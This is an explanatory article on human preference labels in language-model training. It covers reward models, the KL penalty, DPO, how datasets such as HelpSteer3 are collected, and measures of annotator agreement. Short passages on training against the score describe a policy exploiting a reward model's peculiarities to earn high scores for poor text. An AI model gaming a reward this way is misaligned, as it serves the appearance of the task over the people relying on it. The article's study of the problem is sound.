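# Human preference labels for training language models: how reliable they are, what they cost and what whole-response judgements leave out

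## What is a preference label, and how does it train a language model?

A preference label is a record that a person compared two responses to the same prompt and judged one better. The person, called an annotator, is usually a paid contractor, and a response is the complete text that a model returns to a prompt. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to adjust a model that can already produce fluent text, so that its answers come closer to what people want. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

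In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asked what to bring and what to do on his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach the next day with a girl he had met at a festival. Summary A, from one model, began "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and included his two questions. Summary B, from another model, began "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and included a request for tips and the fact that he was nervous and excited. If an annotator reads the post and picks B, the dataset gains one row containing the post, the two summaries and the choice of B. The row does not record the reason for the choice, such as whether the annotator liked the mention of cycling or the words "first ever", or found A flat.

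### From a choice to a score

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers use the term "policy" for the model being trained, viewed as this distribution.

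One choice about one post is of no direct use for the next post. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. They started from a language model that they had already tuned on summaries and added a final layer that outputs a score. No annotator ever supplies the score itself. The comparisons constrain only the differences between scores, through an assumption from 1952 known as the Bradley-Terry model:

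P(B preferred to A) = logistic(r(B) − r(A)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The formula implies a loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

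loss = −log logistic(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model currently scores B one point above A, it gives B a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chooses B, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chooses A. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for a choice of B and 0.73 for a choice of A. The surprising label therefore produces a gradient nearly three times as large as the expected one, whether the annotator had a good reason for choosing A or chose it by mistake.

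Adding five points to every score would not change the predictions. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the average score of the human-written summaries in their data to zero.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the logistic curve at Anthropic on comparisons they had kept out of training. For each size of score gap, they measured how often annotators had chosen the higher-scoring response. The results followed the curve very closely for a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. For one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators chose the higher-scoring response slightly more often than the curve predicted. Earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had altered the formula by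 assuming that people answer at random one time in ten, because they go on making mistakes even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption, the probability that a person chooses the higher-scoring option is 0.71 for a gap of 1 and never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap.

If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that preferences can form such cycles when the choice is complex, and that they shift with the framing of the question. He also argues that a single number ends up combining helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. Scores can have all these problems and still be well calibrated on average. Good calibration shows that the scores predict choices well across many pairs, but it doesn't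 establish what they measure.

### Training against the score

Once the reward model is trained, the developer can train the policy for a while without new labels from annotators. The policy generates a summary of a new post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, in most of this work proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's token probabilities to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The process then repeats with another post. In the Reddit work, the reward model scored each summary once, as a whole, and gave no reward at intermediate tokens.

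Left to itself this process drifts. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and a policy that moves far from them can find text that scores well and reads badly. The standard remedy subtracts a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π₀ the model from which training started, and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy is 150 times as likely as the starting model to produce a given summary, that summary loses about half a point. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy near text that the reward model can evaluate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single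 kind of answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Bai and colleagues measured this danger by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's responses with the other. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains appeared in both models' scores. Beyond that point, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement came from peculiarities of that one model.

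### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning of this kind is laborious because it involves training several models and generating new text throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that pursues the same objective by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The method is derived with a short piece of algebra.

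For any reward r, the policy that earns the highest penalised reward has a known form:

πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

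r(x, y) = β log[πᵣ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training, π, in place of πᵣ leaves a loss that contains nothing but probabilities a language model can supply:

loss = −log logistic(β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] − β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)])

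In the beach date example, with β at 0.1, if training has so far raised the log-probability of summary B by 4 and lowered that of A by 6, the implied score gap is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers B is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, the same figures as before. The next update makes B more likely and A less likely, with a weight equal to the probability currently given to the wrong order, here 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the language model could degenerate.

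In the DPO paper's experiments on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. The two methods have the same optimal policy under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but they differ in practice. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new text for a reward model to score. In both methods, labels enter through the same logistic function, and a wrong label pushes training in the wrong direction.

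### Why comparisons, and where the method came from

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind explained why it is not enough for a developer to write a scoring rule or to pay people to write good answers for the model to imitate. Nobody knows how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough rule often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what its writer wanted. Demonstrations fail when people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot perform it, as with a simulated body with many joints and a form unlike a human's. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers could train behaviours for which they had no scoring rule, such as a backflip.

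Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2, in 2019. Their annotators picked the best of four continuations of a text, and 5,000 of these choices were enough to change the model's style. People preferred the tuned model to the original 86% of the time. In early trials, the researchers had asked for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent ones. Training on summaries was less successful, as after 60,000 labels the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some annotators treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 comparisons and supervised their annotators more closely. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated examples.

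In 2022 the method moved from single tasks to general assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers and then rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Many of the prompts were real requests from OpenAI's customers. Annotators preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily, so they should not be counted as 36 independent labels. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

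Bai and colleagues applied comparisons to open-ended conversation in the same year. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". For about five weeks, they retrained their models roughly weekly and gave the new versions to the annotators, so that the comparisons covered text the current model produced. Such comparisons are called on-policy data.

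### Human comparisons in 2026

Several other signals now replace some human preference labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced AI feedback, in which a language model supplies preference labels in place of a person. It used AI feedback for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Where a task has a correct answer, a program can check a mathematical result or test a piece of code, and the outcome serves as the reward. A program can also help to build comparisons without an annotator. For example, a developer asks a model for a text in lowercase, asks again without that condition, and marks the lowercase response as the better one. A language model can also grade each response against a list of written criteria. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two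 tones is kinder.

Developers do not disclose how much of a current model's training depends on human choices. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. The developers' own documents confirm that they use preference data but give little idea of how much. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among more than ten trillion tokens of text, a phrase that fits human and AI labels equally well. Anthropic's system card for the same model has a section on crowd workers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists both synthetic data and human-generated text. The form used for these summaries asks for a size range and a general description of each kind of data, so a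 company can complete it without giving a breakdown. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra attributes better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by a person, a program or another model.

As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it; the largest recent public sets are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Many new teams skip human labels and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Detailed evidence on how people make these judgements therefore comes mostly from research datasets and papers that laboratories published when the method was new.

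## How are comparisons between responses collected?

Anyone collecting comparisons must choose the prompts, the models that answer them, the people who judge the answers, and a rule for combining several judgements into one label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these choices for an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 samples and publishes the annotators' guidelines. Each sample contains a conversation, two possible replies to its last message, and judgements from three to five people on which reply is better. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part.

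### Prompts

Developers want prompts that resemble what users will ask, which is difficult before a model has users. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to write the first prompts. Later they used prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, taking at most 200 from each user. They never divided one user's prompts between the training and test data, so that a model could not do well on the test by having seen the same person's requests.

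Wang and colleagues took prompts from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT. Prompts about code and prompts in languages other than English came from ShareGPT, which holds about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered up to April 2023. General and scientific prompts came from WildChat, which has about a million conversations and runs to April 2024. One drawback of old prompts is that people may have asked easier questions in early 2023 because models were weaker then, especially outside English. Two newer models may answer an easy question equally well.

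Annotators also had to flag and skip many prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, questions about events after July 2024, and unsafe requests, even those with a fictional purpose, such as bomb-making instructions for a novel. The dataset therefore contains almost no evidence about how people want a model to answer someone who asks for help with depression.

### Responses

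For each prompt, Wang and colleagues generated one response from each of two models, chosen from 17 that were popular in August 2024. These ranged from a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters to Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. An annotator has little to go on if the two responses are nearly identical, as when ChatGPT once offered Lambert two replies with almost the same content. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared ways of selecting pairs by training the same base model on datasets built with each method. A language model supplied the labels, so the results may not carry over to human annotators.

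Lambert points out that the preferred response is only better than the alternative on the screen, not necessarily good, and that a model can still learn from a well-labelled pair in which both responses are wrong.

Developers seek on-policy data because models differ in their phrasing, formatting and errors. If annotators compare only other models' text, the reward model may learn to detect faults specific to those models and miss the policy's own. Lambert uses the term loosely, for data from the current family of models. He says that on-policy data is particularly important for effective RLHF, but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

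HelpSteer3-Preference is off-policy data for most of the people who use it, because the model they are training did not write the responses. Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.3 70B, which was not among the 17 models. With a reward model trained on the English comparisons, Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with an AI judge, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Comparisons of other models' text can evidently be useful. But they did not collect a matching set of Llama's own responses, so the experiment does not show how much better on-policy data would have been.

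### Conversations with several turns

In a longer conversation, annotators usually judge only the last reply. They can also compare replies at every turn, with the conversation continuing from whichever reply they choose. In training, everything before a judged reply serves as its prompt, so one conversation can yield several training examples. Lambert mentions that it is unsettled whether the person having the conversation should also judge the replies. Someone who has just told the model an opinion may reward it for agreeing, which a separate judge could avoid. But a reply must be chosen immediately for the conversation to continue, which makes using a separate judge impractical.

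Wang and colleagues reused old conversations instead of holding live ones. They did not want text by ChatGPT in their data, so they kept the users' messages and replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from their 17 models. A user's next message may then not fit the new reply. For example, the user might ask for more detail on the second suggestion when the new reply contains only one. Before annotation began, the researchers read about a hundred of these conversations and found that such mismatches were rare. They told annotators that even when a conversation made no sense, they should judge the final reply by how well it dealt with the situation.

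### Annotators and their instructions

The contractors who worked on InstructGPT had passed a screening test of how well they recognised harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA used Scale AI to recruit and manage annotators for the general, scientific and code prompts, and Translated for the multilingual ones. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific prompts, work experience in software engineering for the code prompts, and fluency in the relevant language for the multilingual ones. About 57% of the annotators for general prompts were in the United States. For code prompts, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

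The choice of company may affect the labels. Judgements from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better", the middle of three strengths of preference, while those from Translated's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspected that Scale AI trains its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, but they also thought that Translated's multilingual prompts might have been easier. Because the two companies worked on different prompts, the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

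Annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model. If an annotator pasted both responses into a chatbot and copied its verdict, the dataset would record AI feedback as human. Both companies took measures against this.

Written guidelines define which response is better when the two have different faults. NVIDIA's annotators had to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity of language counted only when responses were otherwise equal. Annotators also had to weigh mistakes by their effect instead of counting them. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Annotators should prefer an answer that correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city to one that gives the right date and city but names England, even though the first has two mistakes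 and the second has one.

Guidelines can also produce labels that do not suit a later use. For code, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. They then trained a reward model on the code comparisons alone and tested it on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which only correctness decides the better response. The model chose correctly in 54.8% of the coding pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention to style may explain the low score.

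*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how a model should use stored information about a person, gave participants less direction. The researchers asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, and avoided presenting a more personalised answer as the better one. This gives a more natural preference, but leaves each participant to decide what matters in an answer.

### The interface

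Lambert calls the design of annotation interfaces more art than science, because researchers have not studied well how small changes affect people's behaviour. Interfaces differ, for example, in how they show formatting. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted annotators to see tables and lists as a user would, and counted good formatting in a response's favour. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), annotators worked in spreadsheets that showed the raw symbols for headings and bold type, and were told to ignore them. Annotators could easily judge the same pair of responses differently under the two arrangements.

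The order of the responses may also affect which one annotators prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggested that people may favour whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* assigned the labels A and B at random for each item and hid the models' names, which rules out the explanation about stronger models. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average judgement was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so any overall preference for one position was very small.

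A hired annotator usually judges answers to somebody else's question and, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, may misread what that person wanted. Some products avoid this by showing two replies to the user who asked. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a dataset for which people asked two unnamed models to build a website and voted for the result they preferred. To filter out careless or uninformative votes, the researchers removed ties and pairs of websites that differed in less than 5% of their characters, and kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. This left 6,858 comparisons.

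### The answer scale

The simplest format is a binary choice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long research reports and had to choose one from each pair. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Annotators could also rate their confidence as low, medium or high, but the researchers used these ratings only to select pairs for another round of judging. They expected a careful comparison to take 10 to 15 minutes, and sent back any pair that someone had judged in under three minutes.

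NVIDIA's annotators compared responses on a six-point scale. A score of −3 means that Response 1 is much better, −2 that it is better and −1 that it is slightly better, and the positive scores mean the same for Response 2. The scale has no zero. Wang and colleagues explained in 2024 that a forced choice discourages people from staying neutral and makes them look harder for small differences. Annotators also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words for their choice.

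Forcing annotators to choose can also hide ties. Under NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines, annotators who thought two responses were equally good had to mark the shorter one as slightly better. The dataset then records a tie-break as a preference, and a reward model trained on enough of these could learn to score short responses higher. In HelpSteer2-Preference, some annotators wrote that the two responses were equal even though they had to pick one.

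Other scales allow a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could rate two responses as "about the same" or one as slightly or much better. The researchers later tested models only on the "much better" judgements, because participants who repeated the task three days later often reversed their slight preferences.

NVIDIA's scale has one further option, "neither response is valid", so that annotators don't have to choose a winner when both responses are so bad that the choice would be pointless. In an example from the 2024 guidelines, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

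Rankings, such as those collected for InstructGPT, take more time per prompt but produce many pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, many of which follow from the others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible rankings | Possible outcomes if each pair were a separate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 |
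| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 32,768 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | about 2.1 million |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | about 268 million |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | about 69 billion |

Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so an annotator who misreads one response can get up to eight pairs in the data wrong.

### Ratings of single responses

An annotator can instead score each response separately, often from 1 to 5. Ten responses then need ten ratings, whereas comparing every pair would take 45 judgements. A developer can turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. But people use the numbers differently, and a five-point scale is coarse.

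Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rated each response before they compared the two. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated closely with the strength of preference, at 0.90. But annotators showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which ratings alone would have recorded as ties. People who have just rated two responses will also probably try to be consistent when they compare them, which would inflate the correlation.

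In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal and colleagues found much more conflict. They converted ratings into comparisons, checked them against direct comparisons of the same responses, and reported that about 60% of the feedback could give contradictory preferences depending on the format. Across the 500 comparisons in the human part of the study, people judged the responses equal in 30.9% of direct comparisons and 40.8% of those derived from ratings. Many of the contradictions are therefore probably a tie in one format and a choice in the other, rather than opposite choices. When two responses had different ratings, the ratings matched the direct comparison more often than not. The annotators' explanations suggested that the format had affected which qualities they cared about.

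Disagreement between the formats does not show which is more reliable. To test this, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate and compare the same items, but the items were Chinese paintings, not text. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, assessed 150 paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition. The researchers derived one ranking of the paintings from each expert's ratings and another from the same expert's comparisons. They then measured how similar the experts' rankings were with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they equalised the numbers.

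Comparisons were worse for setting a scale, because they ranked the paintings without showing whether the best one was excellent or merely the best of a poor group. Zhao and colleagues set the scale using ratings on which the experts closely agreed. An expert can look back and forth between two paintings quickly, which is harder with two long texts, so comparisons may not have as large an advantage for text. However, Zhao and colleagues cite a machine translation study in which annotators agreed more when they saw translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

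Format may matter less for training than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same HelpSteer2 responses, then tested them on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7. These gaps are small, and the NVIDIA group later criticised RewardBench as nearly saturated and distorted by artefacts in its pairs.

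### From several judgements to one label

Some filtering removes judgements from people who did not do the task properly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. NVIDIA's rule also removes disagreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues dropped any sample that at least one annotator had marked "neither response is valid". From the remaining judgements of each sample they kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the sample if those three still differed by more than 2 points. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. The table applies the rule to four sets of judgements.

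| Judgements | Three closest | Largest difference | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.33 | Response 2 better (2) |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | not computed | dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | tie (0) |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.33 | Response 2 better (2) |

Wang and colleagues published the ties but did not train reward models on them. The scale has no zero, so the only opposing judgements within 2 points of each other are −1 and 1, and any mixture of three of these rounds to a tie. As a result, all three remaining judgements favour the same response in every pair used for training. This makes the dataset look very consistent, and agreement figures calculated after the filtering are weak evidence of how often the original annotators agreed.

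The problem is worse in the last row of the table, where two of five people thought Response 1 much better, but the rule discards both of their ratings and records a clear win for Response 2. Wang and colleagues regard large disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators overlooked something. The filter removes tasks of both kinds, so it probably removes many of the pairs on which people's tastes really differ. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a nearly identical rule removed 10% of tasks for disagreement, and a further 22% of the samples were ties. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) instead studied open-ended requests to which several answers may be equally good, and published 31,250 individual ratings and comparisons so that others could see the spread.

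When computing the loss, many developers use only the sign of the remaining number, which identifies the preferred response. In the 2024 work, Wang and colleagues got better results by multiplying the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. If the reward model already scores the preferred response one point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31, and a label of "much better" triples it to 0.94. Meta's Llama 2 team had instead subtracted the strength from the score gap before applying the logistic function. For the same pair, this gives a high loss of 2.13 even though the model ranked the responses correctly. On RewardBench, the reward model trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7, while those trained with the subtracted version and the ordinary loss both scored 91.5.

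### Delivery in batches

Developers who buy comparisons from a company usually receive them in weekly batches. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs for six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions, and the buyer discards more of the early data because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model. This schedule suits on-policy collection because each batch can compare responses from the latest model. Meta collected data for Llama 2 this way, in 14 stages.

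Developers may also be unable to postpone a batch of comparisons, because vendors assign their annotators weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book people for mathematics and code well in advance. If the developer's training process isn't ready, or the updated model is no better than the old one, annotators go on comparing responses from a model that the developer doesn't trust. Lambert regards it as a normal part of the business that some of the data never contributes to a final model. Buyers rarely release the data publicly, because vendors' standard contracts often forbid it.

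## How often do annotators agree?

A developer can measure agreement only where at least two people judge the same pair of responses, and most pairs get a single judgement. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. They also published a hard case in which seven people compared two summaries of a Reddit post. The woman who wrote the post dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14 and she feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A mentioned doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, though she had not quite expressed the latter. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and causing offence. Four people chose A and three chose B.

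The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. For a larger group, one can average this rate over every pair of annotators. If four of seven annotators choose A and three choose B, then 6 of the 21 pairs agree on A and 3 agree on B, so the agreement rate for that item is 9/21, or 43%.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins to choose between two responses agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators exceed that kind of luck:

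kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall shares of A and B. The table shows three hypothetical sets of 200 comparisons. The annotators agree on 150 in each set, and only how often they choose A changes.

| Each annotator chooses A | Both A | Both B | Different | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
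|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75 | 75 | 50 | 75% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.50 |
| 80% of the time | 135 | 15 | 50 | 75% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 0.07 / 0.32 = 0.22 |
| 85% of the time | 145 | 5 | 50 | 75% | 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% | 0.005 / 0.255 = 0.02 |

In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use what it has stored about a person's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. On another question, where the labels split about evenly, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. The kappa of 0 is not evidence that the annotators were careless, because one rejection is too few to show whether they could recognise pairs that should be rejected.

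This problem mostly doesn't affect forced choices between two responses, provided that the developer shuffles which response is A. Each label then comes up about half the time, and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. The problem does occur when most items deserve the same label, as when annotators mark responses safe or unsafe and nearly all are safe.

Cohen's kappa is for two people, while Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups and allows different people to judge different items. Fleiss' kappa averages the items' agreement rates, each calculated as for the wedding post, and estimates chance agreement by summing the squares of each label's overall share. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their average agreement rate was 71.4%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which equals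 (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 with chance agreement at 0.5.

Skewed labels lower Fleiss' kappa too. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether retrieved documents supported a response's claims. But 86% of responses had the label "fully supported". That label alone puts chance agreement at about 74%, so kappa can be at most about 0.4.

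Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, and a table in their appendix gives the agreement between a researcher and an annotator as 44% for one task and 38% for another. Both rates are above the 25% expected by chance, though they would be below chance for a choice between two texts. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three matched on 39.18% of items and exactly two matched on 52.54%, so the average agreement between pairs of annotators was 56.7%. If annotators used the four labels equally often, kappa would be 0.42, almost the same as for the research reports, although the raw rate is 15 points lower. If they used some labels more than others, chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower.

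On a scale with several strengths of preference, ordinary kappa counts "better" against "much better" as a complete mismatch. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the distance between the scores instead:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

On NVIDIA's scale from −3 to 3, each pair of scores adds the square of their difference to the sum of squares. Scores of 2 and 3 add 1, and scores of −3 and 3 add 36. Scores of −1 and 1 add 4, but so do scores of 1 and 3, even though both annotators then prefer Response 2. Weighted kappa therefore combines disagreement about which response is better with disagreement about how much better it is, and a reader can't convert it into an agreement rate.

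Chance-corrected agreement also falls when scores bunch together, because raters would then differ less by chance. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of single responses and reported an initial weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness but only 0.169 for coherence. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 in the finished dataset, so annotators had little variation to agree on.

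### Reported figures

In early work on language models, two people agreed on roughly two-thirds of comparisons or slightly more. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves at a similar rate, 73% (±4 points). The researchers' agreement was about 65% on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% on those they had discussed.

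Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group from the same companies who had not taken the screening test. The unscreened group's higher agreement may not mean that it judged better. Bai and colleagues found agreement of only about 63%, but they measured it between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers rather than among crowdworkers. That figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were unusually hard because their reward model also did several points worse on them.

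More time and expertise have not raised agreement much. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared professional work from their own occupations, spending over an hour on the average comparison, and agreed 71% of the time. This work was much harder to judge than a Reddit summary, so the extra time may still have helped. *HREF* (2024) reports 67.0% agreement between each annotator and the other three who judged the same responses, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across kinds of task. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 randomly chosen pairs was nearly 80%.

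Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer, but 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. *RMB* (2024) reports 70% agreement for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

Two large public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, include every individual judgement. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, including the judgements that NVIDIA had thrown out of HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2 they used differences between ratings as preferences, so a 4 for one response and a 2 for the other counted as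 a strong preference. Annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

In the table, "before" means before any removal of judgements or pairs for disagreement.

| Source | Task | Annotators | Statistic | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Paid annotators | Agreement 72% | Before, without indifferent judgements |
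| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to instructions | Screened contractors; unscreened contractors | Agreement 72.6%; 77.3% | Before |
| Bai and colleagues | Conversation | Researchers against crowdworkers | Agreement about 63% | Before, without the weakest preferences |
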